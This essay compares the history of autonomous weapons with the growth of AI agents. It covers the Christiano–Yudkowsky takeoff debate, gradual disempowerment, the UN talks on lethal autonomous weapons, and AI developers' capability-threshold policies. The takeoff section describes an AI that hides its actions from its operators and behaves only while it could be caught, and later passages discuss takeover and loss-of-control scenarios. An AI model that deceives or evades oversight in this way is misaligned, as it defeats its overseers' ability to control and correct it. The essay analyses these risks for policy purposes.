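Improvements to the Phalanx naval gun did not improve torpedoes, and the Harpy's radar receiver could not recognise a tank. But a language model that gets better at reasoning may improve at programming, bookkeeping and legal research in the same release. Agents are therefore more likely than weapons to take over tasks in many occupations at about the same time, which would feel sudden even if each ability had grown steadily. Office workers also see agents every day, while few people ever see a naval gun, so agents are harder to overlook.

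Agents also improve much faster than weapons did. The Phalanx took seven years to get from a prototype on a ship to its first production installation. At their recent rate of doubling every 3.6 months, agents' time horizons would double 23 times in seven years. Faster growth does not make a jump more likely, but it makes gradual progress much less reassuring. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. It describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, which is less time than diplomats spent discussing autonomous weapons without agreeing on a definition.

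AI agents are also easier to copy than weapons. A navy has to buy a gun for every ship and train every crew, but an AI company can upgrade all its customers overnight. This is a reason to forecast sudden jumps in use, though none appeared in Anthropic's figures on how long Claude Code worked without interruption. A company can also withdraw a hosted model overnight, which is much easier than collecting 200,000 drones, but it cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded to their own computers.

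New weapons go through military tests, legal reviews and a chain of command. The American LOCAAS munition passed its tests but never entered service because senior officials rejected it. A programmer can give an agent blanket approval with one setting, without sign-off from anyone senior. Permission should therefore grow faster for agents than it did for weapons, and less visibly. The contrast is sharpest in programming and weaker in banks, hospitals and airlines, which have their own rules. But companies that sell agents publish figures about them, while navies do not publish their firing logs. Agents in public use are therefore easier to track than weapons, though the agents that AI companies use in-house are not.

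Finally, AI agents already help to design their successors, which no weapon has ever done. METR estimates that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in October 2026, mostly because of AI. Of all the differences between weapons and agents, this is the strongest reason to forecast acceleration. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether it also means there will be a jump.

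### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Both men argue about "takeoff", the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from modest to overwhelming. Christiano expects it to be continuous. In a 2018 essay he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth of about 3 per cent a year, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast.

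His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse one will be nearly as useful, so companies will make a great deal of money from it and invest heavily in improving it.
3. In an industry where everybody has already invested heavily, the easy gains are gone and no single project can leap far ahead.

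Christiano thinks the Go-playing program AlphaGo looked like a jump because a large laboratory had entered a field that had attracted little money. He thinks nobody could do the same in a field where companies were already spending trillions.

Yudkowsky objects mainly to the second step, arguing that a system can share 95 per cent of its successor's technology and have almost none of its effect. Chimpanzees share most of the machinery of the human brain but came nowhere near reaching the Moon. His more worrying example is deception. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators would have a reason to behave, because they would catch it if it didn't, but an AI that could hide everything would have no such reason. The improvement from the first AI to the second may be small and take only hours, yet the behaviour would change completely.

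He also compares AI that improves AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose, as a toy model, that each improvement leads to *k* further improvements in the next round of research. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. In general:

**total improvement = 1 ÷ (1 − k), as long as k is below 1**

The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 1,000 when it is 0.999, and unlimited when it is 1 or more. A small, smooth increase in *k* can therefore turn research that gradually stops into research that grows without limit.

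How suddenly the total runs away depends on how long each round takes. After 1,000 rounds, the total is about 630 with *k* at 0.999 and about 1,700 with *k* at 1.001, so the two projects would still look fairly similar. After 10,000 rounds, the totals are 1,000 and 22 million. Those 10,000 rounds take more than eight centuries if each lasts a month, but a week if each lasts a minute. Research that needs long training runs and large experiments is closer to Christiano's picture, while agents that could improve one another without waiting for them would be closer to Yudkowsky's.

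Christiano does not think continuous progress is necessarily safe. In the debate he discussed AI research whose doubling times shrink from 12 months to six and then three. If they kept halving, all the doublings would occur within two years. The curve would have no jump, but anyone who waited until the second year to act would have very little time.

Christiano would count more outcomes against his own view than Yudkowsky would. Christiano said he would be wrong if a "weird powerful prototype" went straight from doing nothing to changing the world, or if human gatekeepers always stopped AI from doubling the speed of research. Yudkowsky would accept 10 per cent growth in the world economy in a year, if AI clearly caused it, as the beginning of what Christiano had predicted. But years of steady improvement in coding tools would not surprise him much, because his theory is mainly about what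 happens after a threshold. Christiano objected that a view that rules out so little in advance should not get credit whenever something surprising happens. That objection seems right, although a theory can be hard to test and still be true.

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to record one testable disagreement. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an AI less than an 8 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. They scored the bet in bits, a measure of how much better one forecast did than the other. If the forecasts are taken as exactly 8 and 16 per cent, a gold medal would give Yudkowsky log₂(16 ÷ 8), or one bit, and no gold medal would give Christiano log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit.

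In July 2025 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had performed at gold-medal level. One commenter thought this fell slightly short of the bet's terms but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. A one-bit win would mean that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, though Christiano thought a smaller change was reasonable because neither had studied the question carefully. The bet was also about when AI would reach a certain level, and a smooth but fast trend could have reached it in time.

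Developments since then mostly favour Christiano. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and much faster programming well before anything more dramatic. Coding agents have improved in that way, and METR's figure for Anthropic is close to the doubling of research speed he described, though it covers one company rather than the whole field. Yudkowsky can still reply that AI has not yet reached his threshold.

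### Gradual disempowerment

If Christiano is right, people may get years of warning and still lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and governments without a sudden takeover. No AI would have to seek power or plan a betrayal. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including worker, decision-maker and companion. An employer who replaces staff with agents, for example, no longer has to keep the staff content, and a government that taxes the agents' output depends less on its citizens.

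*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people could keep their formal authority after losing effective influence. Something close to this happened on a small scale to the Patriot crew who shot down a British jet in 2003. They had full authority to hold fire but almost no independent information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to armed forces, where human control might shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before people had given up their authority. It recommends tracking human influence over time, as economists track a time series.

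In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds these scenarios too smooth because every feedback loop in them makes the danger worse and hardly anyone resists. Jedlička expects protests, political movements and different choices in different countries, and thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI exists. On this view, technology could progress gradually while society's response changes suddenly.

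The weapons record supports Jedlička on one important point, which is that delegation doesn't only go one way. People took decisions back from machines several times, for example with the Super aEgis II sentry gun and, after the accidents of 2003, with Patriot. These reversals are weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment as a whole, because the armies that reversed course still had people trained to do the work, and a company that has used agents to run its accounts for ten years may not.

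Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to learn how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Until somebody can do that, the group's theory will be hard to refute, because almost any example of delegation could be described as either help or lost control.

### What other technologies would predict

A forecaster who distrusts the comparison with weapons can compare AI with other technologies. For each one, the table measures the time from an early success to a later date by which the technology was doing its main job. It then adds that time to 2025, when the best AI model could complete hour-long tasks about half the time.

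| Class | Early success | Doing the main job | Gap | Added to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Homing torpedo, 1943 | Phalanx gun at sea, 1980 | 37 years | 2062 |
| Aircraft autopilots | First public demonstration, 1914 | Automatic landing with airline passengers, 1965 | 51 years | 2076 |
| Algorithmic trading | Electronic orders at the New York Stock Exchange, 1976 | Most trading in American shares, about 2009 | 33 years | 2058 |
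| Self-driving cars | Five vehicles finish a desert course, 2005 | Driverless taxis open to the public in Phoenix, 2020 | 15 years | 2040 |
| Nuclear weapons | Discovery of fission, 1938 | First use in war, 1945 | 7 years | 2032 |

The forecasts run from 2032 to 2076 and depend as much on the choice of dates as on the choice of technology. Counting America's wartime Mark 56 gun-control system, instead of the Phalanx, as the first automatic air defence cuts the weapons gap to about two years and gives a forecast of 2027.

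For programming, most of these dates are too late, since many users already let agents work with automatic approval. If the agents' own trend continued, they would reach a time horizon of a full working month by about September 2027. The other technologies are more useful for forecasting the shape of the change and what may go wrong than for forecasting its timing.

People may keep supervising AI agents long after the agents can do most of the work, as they have with autopilots. Airliners still carry two pilots, largely because regulators and passengers want them there. The last part of automating a job can also take a long time, as it has with self-driving cars. A car that handles almost every street is still dangerous if it fails on the rest, and an agent that completes half its tasks is similarly far from one that a company can leave unsupervised.

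Algorithmic trading is in some ways a closer match to AI agents than weapons are. The programs are civilian software, firms compete on speed, and a new version can go live in minutes. Machines took over trading gradually, but some failures were abrupt. On 1 August 2012, the American firm Knight Capital lost about 440 million dollars in 45 minutes after installing faulty software. But trading programs do one narrow job, so their history cannot show what happens when the same software is introduced into many occupations at once.

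Nuclear weapons are the best evidence for a jump, and AI Impacts measured an enormous one in their explosive energy per kilogram. Fissile material was so scarce and expensive that their makers had little reason to build a weak prototype first. AI companies also run enormous, secretive projects, but they regularly sell weaker versions of their technology. The nuclear comparison would be much stronger if a company had an internal model far ahead of anything on the market.

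### Did armies hold the technology back?

Militaries handed hardly any further targeting decisions to machines between 1990 and 2015, possibly out of caution. Engineers could perhaps have built weapons that chose many more of their own targets, but armed forces may not have wanted them. If so, the record describes a technology that powerful institutions held back, and it would be a poor guide to AI agents that anyone can buy.

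The cancelled LOCAAS and the automatic modes that crews left switched off are good evidence for this. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to a door that inventors have opened. People still decide whether to go through it.

But caution cannot be the whole explanation. Software was bad at recognising targets on cluttered ground, and the LOCAAS also had technical and cost problems. On warships, where the machine was reasonably reliable and people were too slow, several navies automated the whole sequence from detection to firing within a few years. Armies were most cautious where the technology was also least dependable, so the public record does not show how much each factor mattered. The war in Ukraine does not show this either, because cheap machine vision became available at the same time as the need for it became desperate.

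If caution was the main reason autonomy in weapons grew slowly, use of AI agents should spread faster, since most buyers of agents face no general or lawyer who can forbid it. Where somebody does hold agents back, the eventual change may be more abrupt. Christiano, who generally expects smooth progress, thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. Suppose a company required human approval for every action for 18 months while its agents' time horizons doubled every 3.6 months. When it dropped the requirement, it would be delegating tasks 32 times as long as those it had first thought too risky to delegate.

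## Weapons rules that wait for full autonomy

A government that wants to regulate autonomous weapons first has to describe them. If the description fits only machines that nobody has built, the rule has no effect until somebody builds one, no matter how much of the targeting existing weapons already do. British policy worked this way for years, but American policy mostly did not. Diplomats at the United Nations didn't agree on a description until 2026, and they still have no binding rule that uses it.

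### What Britain and the United States counted

In 2011 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for a machine "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". If an admiral told such a machine to keep a strait open to merchant ships, it would have to work out for itself whether to sink a patrol boat, follow it or leave it alone. The Phalanx, a gun with an automatic mode carried by British warships, was not even a step towards this, so Britain could say that it had no plans to build autonomous weapons.

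The American directive of 2012 classified weapons by whether a person or the machine selects the target. A machine can select a target without understanding anything, so the directive covered weapons already in service. It took effect a year and a half before the UN talks began. A government therefore did not need an international definition or a breakthrough in AI to start regulating.

A supervised gun on a crewed ship is exempt from the senior review, though the military still has to test it realistically, train its operators and have lawyers review it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal one, for an urgent military need. In the terms used for AI rules, the testing and training duties are present-capability rules. The senior review is more like a threshold rule, because it applies only when the military wants something less familiar than a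 ship's gun.

Campaigners for a treaty also accepted existing defences, writing in 2020 that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control. This view made political sense, since hardly any state would sign a treaty that took away its navy's missile defences. But an operator who has a few seconds to stop a gun has meaningful control only under a loose definition of the term.

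### How practice sets a standard

Ingvild Bode, Tom Watts and Hendrik Huelss think diplomats approved the way crews use existing weapons by setting those weapons aside as uncontroversial and discussing future ones instead. In their view, norms, or shared ideas of what is acceptable, come from what armed forces design, buy and practise as well as from what diplomats sign. For decades, crews have run air defence systems that leave the operator a passive role and very little time. Hardly any government objected that this was too little control. Armed forces kept buying systems and training crews as though this level of control were ordinary, until it became the accepted minimum without anybody having proposed or debated it.

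Turkey's delegate came close to saying this on 4 September 2026, the last day of the UN expert group's work. According to an automatic UN transcript, Turkey accepted the group's wording on human control on the understanding that it allowed autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection". That description fits a ship's gun in automatic mode. Turkey interpreted the new text in light of an old practice, as the norm argument would predict.

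The argument is weaker for cases where practice moved toward more control. The American military put Patriot crews under tighter control after the shootdowns of 2003, and buyers of the Super aEgis II sentry gun asked for a human operator. If practice makes norms, these decisions also made norms in favour of more control.

Paul Scharre replies that a standard so strict that existing, accepted weapons fail it misses what is new. People worry about autonomous weapons because they expect machines to make choices that machines have not made before. If the standard also rules out a gun that has defended ships since 1980, it can't help anyone distinguish the new danger from established practice.

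Much of this disagreement depends on whether a rule bans the weapons it covers or only regulates them. Scharre's point is strong against a ban, because a ban broad enough to cover the Phalanx would either fail or leave sailors exposed to missiles. It is much weaker against duties such as training crews properly and showing them an aircraft's altitude. Those duties cost a navy little, and Bode and Watts's accident cases suggest that they save lives. A treaty could cover both old and new weapons and ban only some of them.

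In their 2017 study for SIPRI, Boulanin and Verbruggen had similarly advised governments to stop centring the talks on "full" autonomy and to look at how autonomy in particular functions changes what people control. Nine years later the expert group adopted a description that does not require full autonomy.

### Talks by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties held informal meetings from 2014 and decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a voluntary declaration, so governments were postponing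 the question of whether it would be binding. The group also had to work by consensus, which in the CCW means one objection can block a decision.

Part of the difficulty was defining what to ban. Just Security's *Expert backgrounder what to watch for at this weeks pivotal international meeting* explains that an autonomous weapon is a system with certain capabilities, not a particular object like a landmine. Diplomats can't identify such a weapon just by pointing to an object, because the same missile battery can have the capability in one mode and not in the other.

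At the September 2025 session, many delegations argued that a working definition would be enough in place of a finished one, and that a later clause could exempt any weapon a government was worried about, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, told the same session that the draft, though incomplete, was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported negotiating on it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

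By December 2025, the draft *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) had become quite practical. States were to limit the types of targets a weapon could attack, the time and area it could operate in, and "the number of engagements" it could undertake autonomously. The last limit is close to a cap on targets per human decision, a figure nobody publishes for weapons in service. States were also to review any change to an existing weapon that significantly affected how it identified, selected or engaged targets. Such a review suits a weapon like Patriot, which changes mostly through its software. Most of these provisions used the word "should", and the draft left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

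### The description of September 2026

The expert group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and spent most of the first morning on paragraph 25, which describes the weapons. Much of the argument concerned weapons that armies already had, according to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

China wanted to exclude weapons that had "existed for long" and to define lethal autonomous weapons as designed to kill people. Switzerland warned that a test based on design would shift attention from what a weapon can do to what its makers say it is for. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already has this problem. It covers only those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, so it leaves out white phosphorus shells that armies buy to make smoke, even though the shells also burn people.

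Brazil's delegate said that one sentence of the paragraph was there to avoid capturing fire-and-forget weapons, such as missiles that find their own way to a target a person has chosen. That sentence excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Brazil worried about a munition that is sent after a specific target but then circles for hours or days while the situation on the ground changes. It wanted to require that people also choose the time and circumstances of the attack.

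Pakistan objected to the word "group". Planners usually define a group of targets by its characteristics, so a government could call "all tanks" a specific group. A munition that hunted tanks across a whole region would then fall outside the description, although the talks had been set up to discuss that kind of weapon.

The text that the group adopted on 4 September is a compromise among these positions. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" if the combination "is capable of" identifying, selecting and fatally attacking a target without an operator intervening. Russia, the United States and India had all asked for some mention of lethality. But the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, and that the group had considered but not adopted tests of a system's design purpose or primary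 function. In answer to Pakistan, he said that a specific group means one that the planners themselves have determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the weapon chooses. American policy already makes much the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

On this reading, old weapons have no general exemption. The Phalanx in automatic mode seems to be covered, even though General Dynamics built it to stop missiles, because it can choose and fire at a piloted aircraft. Britain, which once thought a weapon had to understand a commander's intentions to count as autonomous, joined the consensus.

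| Description | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Software that lists targets for a person to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2011 | No | No | No |
| United States, 2012 and 2023 | Yes, but no senior review needed on a crewed ship | Yes | No |
| UN expert group, 2026 | Probably | Probably | Not while a person determines each target |

The description gives odd results in some hard cases. A Patriot battery appears to enter or leave it when the crew switches modes, since in manual mode the crew determines the specific target. The battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 would therefore fall outside it, though the crew knew almost nothing about the aircraft except what the computer displayed. A government could reply that approving a symbol on a screen is not the same as determining a target, but that is open to dispute. The Russian drone that attacked the petrol station in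 Zaporizhzhia is as hard to classify under this text as under the American directive, for the same reason.

The description only determines which weapons the other paragraphs apply to. Chile, France and Pakistan all stressed that covering a weapon does not mean banning it. Governments also kept a clause that lets them modify the description. Italy had wanted to leave any exemptions for particular weapons to the eventual negotiations. The description covers the Phalanx for now, but a navy that wants it excluded can try again.

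### Safeguards that disappeared

In the same week, the United States and Russia forced several safeguards out of the text, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which retells a Washington Post investigation. One safeguard required people to review targets that AI had selected. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same investigation, adds that the two countries removed a passage on ethical considerations and a requirement that autonomous systems work predictably and reliably. They made these changes over about 15 hours in a closed room. Each brought around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and the smaller delegations could not keep up.

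The Washington Post relied on documents and three unnamed people who knew about the closed talks. Austria publicly confirmed part of the story. At a preparatory meeting the following week, its delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and fundamental changes that "a few delegations" had introduced at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

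The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had anticipated some of this. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed predictability and reliability among the things governments had to keep. It also asked them to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying troops in the morning may be a lawful target, but by the afternoon it may be full of commuters, and a weapon trained to recognise the bus won't detect the change. Earlier drafts had included the limit to military objects, but the draft report that the chair circulated in July did not.

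### Is targeting software part of the weapon?

A description focused on weapons can leave out software that recommends targets to people. According to SIPRI, some participants in the talks wanted to include such software because its reported use in Gaza raises similar legal and ethical concerns, but the group's draft description would not cover it.

The wording adopted in September makes this less clear. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari, explains the difference with a military weather station. The station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated. They may still be "operating together", as the new wording puts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a program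 elsewhere may confirm what it is, and whichever launcher is best placed may fire. An hour later, a different sensor, program and launcher may do the same. Sari argues that the new wording, read literally, could include any component capable of contributing.

That would have legal consequences, because Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to check whether each new weapon is lawful. If targeting software is part of a weapon system, a state might have to review it before using it, and perhaps again after major changes. Sari doubts that governments clearly intended this, and the chair said that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. India was uneasy about any reference to components, since most have far more civilian than military uses. Russia, which resisted much else in the text, wanted it to cover systems whose parts are in different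 places.

Armies already use such software on a large scale. According to the Washington Post investigation, the American military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran. That is about one every minute and a half, although many officers may have shared the work. If a person selected each target from the list, the strikes involved no autonomous weapon under the American directive, and probably none under the UN text. A duty to review AI-selected targets, one of the safeguards that disappeared, would have applied whether or not the chatbot counted as part of a weapon.

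### The American directive under revision

The United States was rewriting its own rules while its diplomats negotiated over human control in Geneva. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and ordered it to review the directive annually after that. Counting from 5 June, the deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the expert group adopted its report. InternetUA reported on 27 September that the Pentagon had not published a new version.

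A yearly review could suit a technology that changes in small steps. If terminal guidance gradually turns into autonomous target selection, officials could tighten the wording of "select" within a year, whereas the last revision took more than ten years. They could loosen it just as quickly, since the 2023 exemption for uncrewed vehicles took only a few words. Nobody outside the government can block either change, which is both an advantage and a drawback of using a national directive rather than a treaty.

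### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties to the CCW met again in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a review conference, held about every five years, and had to decide what to do with the expert group's report. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. Jurist, a legal news service, more cautiously describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Under either description, the 98 states were answering a different question from the earlier 42 and then 70, so the three numbers don't show a trend.

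*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the wording through the final days. Løvold favours a treaty and is scathing about the outcome, but the sequence of drafts is clear without Løvold's interpretation.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within a year.
2. By Thursday evening all the important parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Somebody had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
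3. On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was.
4. During the night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates saw a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
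6. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Jurist reports that the experts will continue meeting in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only at the end whether the result will be binding. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The conference did not settle what the instrument should contain, so the experts will also have to consider which existing weapons to exempt.

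Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). There is some basis for that description, since the 2023 mandate covered elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But either Russia or the United States can still stop the instrument from becoming law, and both have shown over the autumn that they are willing to.

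### Definitions or vetoes

The lack of an agreed definition does not fully explain the delay. The group agreed on one in September, after twelve years of talks, but negotiations did not follow in November. By then Russia was objecting to the word "negotiate". Its delegate had told the preparatory meeting in September that there were no convincing arguments for any additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages because they could reduce the harm from attacks. A government that believes this will oppose a treaty under any definition. The American preference for voluntary norms does not depend on a definition either.

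Most other governments were willing to start negotiations without an agreed description. Forty-two of them said so in 2025, when the description was still in dispute. Under majority voting, negotiations would almost certainly have begun by November 2026. Great-power opposition and the consensus rule therefore explain nearly all of the delay over the last year or so.

It is harder to judge how much definitions held up the talks in earlier years. Governments did disagree about what they were discussing. China's 2018 definition, for example, excluded any weapon that could be switched off, and was far from the American one. But a government that dislikes the idea of a treaty can also argue about definitions to stall, and outsiders can't tell this from real disagreement. The 2023 mandate included a promise not to prejudge the instrument's nature, which suggests that governments were already more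 deeply divided over whether it should be legally binding, and that definitions were probably the smaller cause of delay even then.

Governments have negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW before. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) each took less than two years to negotiate. The negotiators on cluster munitions had a serious problem defining what to ban, and solved it by exempting some weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, each able to find a single target. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Ukraine's delegate said in Geneva that the effectiveness of an instrument on autonomous weapons would likewise depend on whether states were ready to accept it. A treaty without the main military powers could come much sooner, but it would not bind the armies that most need such rules.

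High thresholds harmed the talks more by focusing them on the wrong systems than by delaying them. While governments argued about machines that did not exist, they agreed no international standard for how air defence crews should be trained, what their displays should show or what information they should have before firing. Governments would have found such a standard much easier to accept than a ban. The United States had already made many improvements in these areas on its own, after the Vincennes and Patriot incidents, without needing to define autonomy.

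## AI rules built on capability thresholds

AI companies have also written rules for machines that did not exist yet, though they did so deliberately. Since 2023 the leading developers have promised to add safeguards once their models can do certain dangerous things. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, describes how such promises work. If a model has a given capability, the developer must delay its release or further development until certain protections are in place. No weapon ever met Britain's 2011 definition of autonomy, but AI models have already reached some of these capability thresholds, so there is evidence of how companies respond.

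### From a dangerous capability to a duty

Karnofsky's main example is about chemical and biological weapons.

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, or tripwire. Here it is the ability to advise someone so well that they have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

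2. Researchers set a test. Ideally they would give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. They can ask novices to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, which is slow and expensive. Most tests are therefore sets of questions, much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, while one that does well may or may not be close.

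3. The developer ties safeguards to the result. Once tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, the developer must make sure that determined users can't get the advice and that terrorists can't steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't do this should not release the model or even store it.

### Thresholds for autonomy and AI research

The thresholds most relevant to AI agency are those for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly explains much of the change, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means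 making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective training by 9 in a year, they would have to multiply it by 81.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to their 2024 baseline, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then tighten security. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate research. The sign of this would be either a superhuman research agent or several months in which new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

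Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also set critical capability levels and allowed for pauses. But as Karnofsky noted, it left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each level needed.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a threshold by how long an agent works without supervision. OpenAI used to track "model autonomy" as a category. In April 2025 it kept self-improvement as a tracked risk but moved two other parts of the category, acting for long periods without direction and surviving by self-copying, to a list of research topics that have no thresholds. Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024, when it decided that reaching its autonomy threshold would trigger only more testing, not stricter safeguards, because it considered such abilities less dangerous than it first thought.

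Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act on their own and conceal that they are doing so. The threshold depends on use and permission as well as capability. Judging by the weapons record, this is an improvement on a threshold based on capability alone, because a gun's automatic mode matters little until a crew switches it on.

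### The European line

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for training computation instead. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate and secure the model, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

A company can estimate how much computation it will use to train a model before training starts, and this amount is much less open to dispute than whether a model is a "superhuman research agent". But computing power is a poor guide to autonomy, because two models with the same training can have very different tools and permissions. Training methods also improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only about 10²⁴ in two years and fall well below the threshold. The European Commission can change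 the threshold, and can designate a model trained with less computation if it thinks the risk is serious enough.

### The case for thresholds

Karnofsky's best argument is that people can agree on a threshold while disagreeing about when AI will reach it. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year can accept the threshold because it would require safeguards when that model arrived, and someone who thinks such a model will never come can accept it because developers of harmless models would have to do little more than test them. A threshold also gives test designers a specific capability to test for and security teams a reason to prepare early.

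Capability-threshold policies have had some success. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its policy after two and a half years and credited it with the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company activated in May 2025 along with other safeguards. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy got busy departments to cooperate on protections they would otherwise have neglected. He was judging his own idea, but he also wrote bluntly about its failures in the same essay. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require developers to have such frameworks.

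OpenAI's Astra model has been the clearest test of these rules so far. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, and it slowed Astra's development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

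OpenAI noticed the danger and added protections before release, as a threshold rule is meant to ensure. But the halt was only partial, and in mid-August some of Astra's training and testing was going ahead under tighter security while much of the rest was still paused. Less than four weeks after the first alarm, the company also judged for itself that its safeguards were good enough.

### Definitions that move

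Governments could keep existing weapons outside a rule by defining its terms to exclude them. AI companies can do the same more easily because they write their own definitions. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it dropped mass manipulation from the risks it tracked. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would also consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously promised to release nothing above medium risk. A tier for harmful manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe. This slightly supports having someone outside the companies decide which risks the rules cover.

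Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision clarified that steady or slowing progress does not meet the test for acceleration, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasons that such a trend will probably continue rather than speed up out of control. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could take over a large share of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as other factors were slowing progress.

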